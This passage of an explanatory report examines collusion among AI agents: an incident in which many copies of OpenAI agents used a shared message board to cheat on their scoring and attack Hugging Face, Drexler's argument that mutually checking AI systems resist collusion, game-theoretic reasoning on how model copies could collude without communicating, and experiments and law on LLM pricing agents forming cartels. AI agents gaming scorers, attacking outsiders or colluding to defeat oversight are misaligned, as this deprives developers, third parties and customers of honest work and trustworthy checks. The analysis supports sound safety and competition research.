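Collusion, as defined earlier, harms people whom the agents' independence was meant to protect. The cheating fits this definition well, because OpenAI needed the agents to work separately for their scores to be meaningful. The attack on Hugging Face fits less well, since OpenAI presumably did not separate the agents for Hugging Face's sake. But METR judges that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, so in practice keeping the agents apart would have protected outsiders too.

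That settles what to call the outcome, but its cause is still unclear. The agents may have had the same goal and acted alike, copied one another, or cooperated because each expected the others to do their part.

Copies of a model can coordinate without any agreement because they tend to have the same ideas. Agents in the July test started two message boards about five hours apart, and the agent that started the second did not know about the first. New arrivals also seemed to understand very terse messages at once. METR suggests that they shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models doing similar work. Such agents need less discussion to settle on a plan than agents without shared context would.

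If a common goal was enough to cause the attack on Hugging Face, a copy working alone should have attacked once it knew how. Researchers could test this by giving single agents the same discovery with no board and no peers. In support of the common-goal explanation, 97 of 100 agents wanted information about the scorer. But the agents' goals were not identical, because OpenAI scored each one on its own task. One agent devised a risky experiment that others later ran, but cancelled its own attempt just before submitting because the risk to its score outweighed the benefit.

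Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% of the agents on the board within hours. Imitation would explain this, but the rise also followed news that the first stage of the attack had worked, which gave each agent a reason to join regardless of how many others had. An experiment could separate the two explanations by holding that news fixed and varying only the number of invented peers taking part, as conformity experiments vary the number of peers that give an answer.

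METR found very few explicit trades among the agents and no sign of free-riding. Some agents volunteered for experiments whose results would arrive only after their own runs had ended, when nobody could repay them. This counts against the idea that they helped because they expected something in return, although many of these volunteers thought they had already ruined their chances of passing and so had little to lose.

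The agents may also have learned during training to cooperate. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. OpenAI's technical report records that agents were already communicating in unexpected ways in May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether copies of a model colluded and whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour. METR's own investigation of this incident covered collaboration but not training.

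The evidence best fits the explanation that the agents were copies with similar goals and a general readiness to help, and that they became an organised group through the board. It is much weaker evidence about whether agents keep cooperating when they could gain by betraying each other, because an agent on the board gained nothing if another failed its task. In contrast, a vending agent that broke a truce took its rivals' customers.

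### Drexler's case that collusion is hard

Some safety strategies would have AI systems check one another. For example, one system might propose a plan while others look for dangers in it. A common objection is that very capable systems would collude against the people relying on them.

Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced technology, answered this objection in a 2019 report and restates his argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six opposite conditions that disrupt it. The last column of the table compares these conditions with the July incident.

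| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Many |
| It works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it | The attack survived a refusal |
| Similar participants | Different histories and opposed objectives | About 95% of attackers were copies of one model |
| Free communication | Few, limited channels | Any agent on the board could write to any other |
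| Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions that others can't see | Several days of visible messages |
| Everyone knows these circumstances | Participants lack this knowledge | Agents could read about one another's situation |

Drexler argues that collusion becomes harder to sustain as the participants become more numerous, more varied and more opposed. He adds that designers can control these conditions, because they decide what each system learns, what its task is and which others it can contact, and that they have practical reasons to choose conditions that disrupt collusion, since varied proposals and independent critics also produce better answers. He concludes that people could get trustworthy answers from a set of systems even if they trusted none of them individually.

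A group of critics is more likely to expose a deceptive plan if its members act independently. Suppose ten systems review such a plan, and each has a 20% chance of exposing it. The chance that all ten stay silent is about 11% (0.8^10) if they act independently, and 80% if they are copies that always act alike. If they act alike half the time and independently otherwise, it is about 45%, so even partial similarity removes much of the benefit of having more critics.

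Five of the six conditions in July favoured collusion, so the incident does not refute Drexler. It shows, however, that a large number of agents offers little protection against collusion when they are alike and can talk freely. None of the agents had the job of exposing the others, as the critics in Drexler's proposal would.

### The case that advanced agents would collude anyway

Critics of this argument say that different goals do not prevent systems from cooperating against people. Suppose two systems want to use the world's resources in different ways, and people may switch both off. Each values control at 1 and being switched off at 0. If they cooperate against the people and then toss a coin for control, each can expect 0.5. They would have nothing to gain from cooperating only if their interests were exactly opposed. The critics add that a designer can't count on trapping systems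 that are much more intelligent.

But the two systems would have to trust each other to honour the coin toss, and the stronger one might prefer to take everything. Either might also gain more by exposing the other to the people in charge. Drexler disputes the premise of this scenario, arguing that advanced AI need not take the form of agents with lasting goals of their own, and that a system built to answer one question at a time may have no interest in control.

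Shared training is a more immediate problem for Drexler's plan. Developers train most large models on similar text, and the errors of models from different companies are strongly correlated. In simulated markets, mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Two critics with the same blind spot would both miss a dangerous flaw without colluding, and the person relying on them would be no better off than if they had colluded.

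Drexler can reply that diversity also comes from giving systems different information, tasks and rewards. A model rewarded for finding faults has an incentive to report them even if it shares its training with the system it is checking. The July records contain weak evidence that the choice of model matters. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 10% of the transcripts that OpenAI selected for their use of the board, but only about 5% of the attackers. It may have been less inclined to join, or its runs may have ended earlier.

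Copies of a model raise a further difficulty because each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the others will do. Suppose two copies check each other's work, and each has hidden a mistake. The table shows what the first copy earns.

| | The other stays silent | The other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 3 | 0 |
| Reports | 5 | 1 |

Let q be the probability that both make the same choice. Then the first copy can expect:

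- 3q if it stays silent
- q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 4q, if it reports

Silence earns more than reporting when 3q is greater than 5 − 4q, or when q is above 5/7 (about 71%). When q is 90%, silence earns 2.7 and reporting earns 1.4. The copies can therefore collude without communicating.

An agent that treats the other's choice as already fixed would reach the opposite conclusion, because reporting earns it 5 instead of 3 if the other stays silent, and 1 instead of 0 if the other reports. Whether copies collude in this way depends on how they reason, and developers have no established method of ensuring that they treat each other's choices as fixed. A designer can avoid relying on how copies reason by counting all copies of a model as one source and having a different system check their work.

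The critics also expect advanced agents to be better than people at making commitments. Two programs might inspect each other's code, or prove how they would act in a given situation, and so cooperate without having to trust a promise. Current agents are far from this, and those in the vending games often broke their agreements. In July, after a case of mistaken identity, some agents began to prove who had written a message, but this doesn't show that the sender will keep a promise.

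Developers cannot yet predict a model's future behaviour from its internal numbers, and other AI systems may find it hard too. If such prediction became possible, an honest system might be able to prove its intentions to people as well. Better means of commitment would then help AI systems cooperate with people as well as with one another.

Limits on communication are central to Drexler's plan, but they may be hard to maintain. Researchers have shown in laboratory settings that models can communicate covertly. The July agents did not need covert methods because they found an open channel that OpenAI had not meant to provide.

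Drexler claims only that some arrangements of AI systems would resist collusion. An example of agents colluding can't disprove that, but it is relevant to whether developers will build such arrangements and maintain them. Running many copies of the best available model is often cheaper and more effective than assembling a varied group, and a connected agent is usually more useful than an isolated one. His third premise, that designers have practical reasons to choose the safer conditions, is therefore the weakest.

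A small experiment could test part of his case. Researchers could recreate a message board like the one in July, give a few agents the task of reporting misconduct and a way to contact a human directly, and vary whether those agents are copies of the others or different models. If the copies reported misconduct as readily as the different models, a clear role would matter more than diversity.

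## Preventing collusion and assigning responsibility for it

A shop can forbid collusion in its agent's prompt, and a developer can train the model to avoid it. A marketplace can change what sellers see or whom they compete with, and a public authority can impose penalties. But not all of them have a reason to act. The shop earns more when prices are high, so it gains little by prohibiting collusion unless someone might punish it for not doing so.

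### A written prohibition and an enforced rule

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a prohibition with external enforcement in *Institutional AI*. They used Lin's two-product market, in which firms can collude by each specialising in one product. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of itself and against the other two, which makes six pairings. Every pairing had 15 runs under each of three conditions:

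- **No governance.** The agents' only goal is to maximise long-run profit.
- **Prohibition.** A notice in the prompt bans coordinating output, dividing the market by specialising, and limiting production to raise prices. It warns that someone may be monitoring the firm's decisions.
- **Enforcement.** Software watches the market and penalises firms that appear to collude.

The enforcement software publishes its rules before the run and repeats the same steps every round.

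1. A program with no LLM in it checks the firms' quantities against fixed thresholds. It looks for firms that change output together or keep it unusually similar, for a product that one firm dominates, and for a firm that concentrates on one product.
2. If the evidence crosses a threshold, a second program can move the firm up a ladder of sanctions. A warning comes first, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of the round's profit, and finally a temporary suspension from the market.
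3. Each agent reads its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover, such as to diversify across products.
4. Two clean rounds earn a credit, which the firm can use to lower its fine by one level.

The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), according to how far specialisation and concentration exceeded the competitive level.

| | No governance | Prohibition | Enforcement |
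|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the average score in all six pairings. If enforcement had no effect, all six averages would move in the same direction only about 3% of the time.

The design rests on a condition for deterrence. Collusion stops paying when

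probability of a sanction × loss from the sanction ≥ extra profit from colluding

The kettle and toaster shops from the earlier example each earned $900 a week by dividing the market and $725 by competing, so colluding gained each shop $175 a week. A fine of 35% of the $900 would cost a shop $315, which is enough to deter collusion if the fine is certain. If the shops are fined only half the time, the expected loss falls to about $158 and collusion still pays. A 75% fine would deter them at those odds, because the expected loss would be about $338.

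The threat alone was rarely enough. The software took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total.

### Why the prohibition did so little

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues argue that a prohibition doesn't bind an agent pursuing profit, because breaking it has no consequences. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation, and pricing agents in two other studies responded to words alone.

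Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated Fish's two-seller experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the prompt that tends to produce high prices, the sellers charged 1.73 on average. When Garra added a warning that the market was monitored, the average fell to 1.58, less than half as far above the Nash price of 1.47. Still, prices stayed above the Nash price in six of the seven runs with the warning.

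When Keppo and colleagues told agents to avoid collusion without explaining how, two patient sellers charged an average of 1.04, barely above their cost of 1.00. If both charged exactly 1.04, each would earn about a tenth of its profit at the Nash price. Customers would benefit, but few firms would keep using an agent that gave up nearly all their profit.

These sellers were also pursuing profit, so the profit motive alone can't explain why the prohibition failed in Lin's market. The notice in Lin's market may have been hard to follow. A seller can avoid overcharging by lowering its price, but Lin's firms each had a product they could make more cheaply, so they would specialise to some extent even under ordinary competition. The notice banned specialising and told each firm to maximise its own profit, but didn't specify how much specialisation was too much.

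When each model played against itself, Grok-4 Fast's average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with the prohibition, while GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Prohibitions therefore seem unreliable, with effects that depend on the model and the wording.

Besides fining the agents, the enforced rule gave them feedback every round and specific advice to diversify. None of the three conditions included the feedback and advice without the fines, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the fines.

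### What enforcement costs

Average profit was 16% lower with enforcement and 4% lower with the prohibition than with no governance. Part of the loss under enforcement is the extra profit from collusion, which the policy is meant to remove, and part of it is the fines.

Customers may not gain as much as the collusion scores suggest. The scores measure specialisation and concentration, which also trigger the penalties. Two firms could avoid the penalties by each making some of both products while keeping total output low and prices high. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds. The prices customers paid would be a better measure of success.

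Penalising specialisation can also waste resources. In the kettle and toaster example, competition leads shop B to make ten kettles a week at $55 each, although shop A could make them for $40. Customers gain about $163 a week on kettles from this competition, but the shops lose $175. Competition law may still give the customers' gains priority, but a rule that pushed firms to diversify beyond the competitive level would waste more. Suspending one of only two firms would leave customers with a monopoly.

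A real authority would also have much less information than the researchers, who knew every cost and the exact demand for each product and so could calculate what competing firms would do. An authority that underestimated a shop's costs might fine it for charging a fair price.

### Damages and an extra competitor

Garra also tried a penalty based on price, and a change to the market itself. For the penalty, a seller's payoff in each period was

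profit − probability of detection × accumulated overcharge

The probability rose with the average market price, and the overcharge accumulated while a seller charged more than the Nash price. This follows a 2005 model by Harrington in which a fixed fine doesn't change the price a cartel eventually settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower that price. If the fine is the same at any price, a cartel that has decided to take the risk might as well charge the most profitable price.

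Garra changed the market by adding a third seller that set its prices at random around 1.47. The table gives the average price of the two LLM sellers with each of Fish's prompts.

| Added to the market | Prompt that favours high prices | Prompt that mentions undercutting | Nash price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| A warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Damages | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
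| A third seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.38 |

Garra didn't tell the agents about the damages, and their notes contained no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. They seem to have responded only to the lower profits. By the last 50 periods, with the prompt that favours high prices, the damages took only about 5% of the sellers' profit.

If both sellers charged the average price, the warning would reduce their profit by about 15%, and damages would reduce it by about 24% before any damages were paid. Competing at the Nash price would reduce it by 29%. With seven runs per condition and one model, the difference between the average prices of 1.58 and 1.51 is weak evidence that damages work better than a warning. Garra tested whether the two prompts still led to different prices, but did not test whether one remedy outperformed another.

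Adding a third seller that sets its prices at random had the largest effect, but an extra competitor lowers prices even when nobody is colluding. The third seller also pushed the LLM sellers' prices below the Nash price for the new market, which Garra notes may be excessive. Using this method in practice would require someone to run a real business with random prices.

A marketplace could instead hide each seller's prices from the other sellers' agents, which lowered prices in the experiment by Bichler and colleagues. That would be hard to maintain in an open shop, since customers need to see prices and a rival's agent can pose as a customer.

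### Training a model not to collude

There is less direct evidence about training. The contrast between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 in the vending games suggests training can make a large difference, but it doesn't show which change in training was responsible.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues propose using their enforcement software to train models. A developer could train a model to imitate agents that complied, or reward it for profit after penalties. They haven't tested either method. An agent rewarded for avoiding penalties might learn to compete, but it might also learn to collude in ways the software doesn't detect.

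Training could also make agents less useful. When Sadab and colleagues trained a small model to hold on to its money, it learned to refuse almost every request. A seller trained to avoid anything that resembles coordination might refuse to match a rival's price cut, or to raise its price when its wholesaler does. A good test would therefore measure the trained agent's profit in competitive markets as well as how often it colludes.

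### What competition law covers

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Independent conduct is unlawful under the Act only if it threatens monopolisation, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 325* (2025), an analysis of a bill on pricing algorithms. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a formal agreement. But EU law lets a firm adapt independently to its competitors' conduct.

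The vending agents that promised each other they would keep prices up left a written record of an agreement. If their owners had told them to make that agreement, using software would be no defence. It is less clear who is responsible if no human intended or knew about the deal. The sellers in Fish's study never agreed on anything, so their high prices would probably be lawful under either system.

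The law can apply to competitors that coordinate through a shared supplier, an arrangement called a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. Maureen Ohlhausen, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, suggested replacing "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If it is illegal for competitors to give Bob their confidential plans and let him tell them all what to charge, it is probably illegal to use software for it too. The US Department of Justice and several states made this kind of claim when they sued RealPage, which supplies pricing software to landlords. However, the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in mid-2025 that federal courts had dismissed cases in which the software used public information and its users hadn't agreed to follow its recommendations.

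California's AB 325 became law in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. WilmerHale's *California Zeroes in on Common Pricing Algorithms* (2025) describes California as the second state, after New York, to restrict pricing algorithms. New York's law concerns rented housing, while California's covers all industries.

The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 325* (2025), defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price. It makes using or distributing one unlawful in two situations:

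- It is part of an agreement to restrain trade.
- The user or distributor coerces someone into adopting the price it recommends.

If two shops run their agents on the same LLM and each agent reads the other shop's public prices, the LLM might well count as a common pricing algorithm under AB 325. But neither of the law's prohibitions applies if the agents settle on a high price without an agreement or coercion. The law therefore leaves most tacit collusion between LLM agents lawful.

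Earlier drafts were broader, and one would have banned algorithms that use competitors' nonpublic data. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) suggests that lawmakers dropped this provision because they worried it would discourage innovation. Even that ban would not have covered agents that use only public prices.

AB 325 may matter more for how a case begins. A plaintiff in California now has to present facts that make an agreement plausible, but not facts that tend to exclude independent action, which Morgan Lewis says plaintiffs in federal court generally must present. More victims of cartels could therefore get far enough to demand the agents' logs. But copies of one model may set the same price with no agreement between their owners, so some innocent firms could also face expensive lawsuits.

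A companion law, SB 763, raised the maximum criminal fine for a company from $1 million to $6 million and added civil penalties of up to $1 million (Alston & Bird, 2025). These penalties also apply only to conduct the law already prohibits.

The gap may already affect customers. Lee cites research on German petrol stations, where margins rose after both firms in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. That software predates LLM agents, and higher margins don't show whether the firms had an agreement.

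### The leader, the follower and the vendor

If lawmakers extended the law to tacit collusion, they would have to decide who is liable, and the firm that keeps prices high may not be the one that gains most, as in Lee's markets.

Suppose two shops sell similar kettles that cost them $20 each. If they competed, each would charge $24, sell 1,400 a year and make a profit of $5,600. Instead, shop A's agent holds its price at $30 and sells 1,000 kettles. Shop B's agent follows at $29 and sells 1,600. A's customers overpay by $6,000 in total and B's by $8,000.

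| Who compensates the customers | What A keeps | What B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $10,000 | $14,400 |
| The leader, A, pays for everyone | −$4,000 | $14,400 |
| The bigger earner, B, pays for everyone | $10,000 | $400 |
| Each shop pays its own customers | $4,000 | $6,400 |

Making the leader pay would discourage agents from holding prices up, and without a leader B would have nothing to follow. But B would keep the most money, and a shop that raised its price first because its costs had risen could be mistaken for a leader. Making B pay everything is harder to defend, because B was the cheaper shop and punishing it would discourage the undercutting that competition depends on.

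Having each shop compensate its own customers, as in Garra's damages formula, is more reasonable. However, B would still keep $800 more than it would have earned by competing, because it took customers from A. California already lets injured parties recover three times their losses for antitrust violations. Tripling the payment would remove B's gain if B always had to pay, but if only one case in three succeeded, the expected payment would be back at $8,000.

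Both shops could blame the vendor of the model. A vendor that supplies many competitors can test its agents against one another, which a shop can't do because it sees only its own agent. But the vendor doesn't write the shops' prompts, and Fish and colleagues found that prompts can change prices substantially. The vendor could then blame a shop's prompt, and the shop could say that nothing in the prompt was wrong.

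Responsibility should fall first on the firm that deploys the agent, because it chooses the agent and its instructions, receives the profit and can override the price. The firm could then recover money from a vendor that had misled it. A vendor should also be directly responsible if its own tests showed that its agents kept prices high and it sold them to competing firms anyway, or if it helped those firms coordinate.

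The strongest objection to liability for tacit collusion is that, without an agreement, a court would have to decide that $24 was the right price and $29 was too high. This objection applies to every row of the table in which someone pays. Competition law normally avoids judging prices, because a shop is free to ask a high price that customers can refuse. Liability for tacit collusion could turn into general price control unless it required further evidence, such as a vendor's test results or an agent's written plan to punish undercutting.

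### Certifying agents before they set prices

With certification, some of this work would happen before the harm occurs. A firm could let an agent set prices only after an independent tester had watched the agent compete in simulated markets and found that it didn't keep prices high.

A 2026 Cooperative AI Foundation memo, developed from a workshop with the Brookings Institution, would supply some of what such a scheme needs. According to the foundation's *New Memo*, the memo recommends evaluations and sandboxes that test how agents behave with other systems, including whether they collude. It also calls for standard agent IDs and model registries, continuous monitoring, incident reporting, and incentives such as liability rules and insurance. The announcement doesn't propose a licence for pricing agents.

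Agent IDs matter because a certificate or a fine is of little use if an operator can restart the same agent under a new name. Insurance could help put a price on mistakes, since an insurer might charge more for an agent that had done badly in tests.

The main difficulty is deciding what to certify. Across all of Garra's runs without a remedy, DeepSeek-V3.1 ended above the Nash price in 76% of runs with one prompt and 29% with the other, so a certificate for the model alone would mean little. A certificate for the model and prompt together would expire whenever the shop edited a sentence of the prompt or the developer updated the model, and frequent retesting would burden small shops most.

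The result also depends on the rivals in the test, since an agent may join a cartel only when invited, as Opus 4.8 did with Fable 5. Agents may behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Testers could reduce both problems by using varied rivals, including some that propose cartels, and by comparing the results with records from real markets.

A certificate could also weaken other safeguards if it protected its holder from liability. A shop with a certified agent would have less reason to check what the agent did after certification, even though the shop would be the first to see prices rise. Certification is therefore safer as an extra condition for using an agent than as a defence when customers have overpaid.
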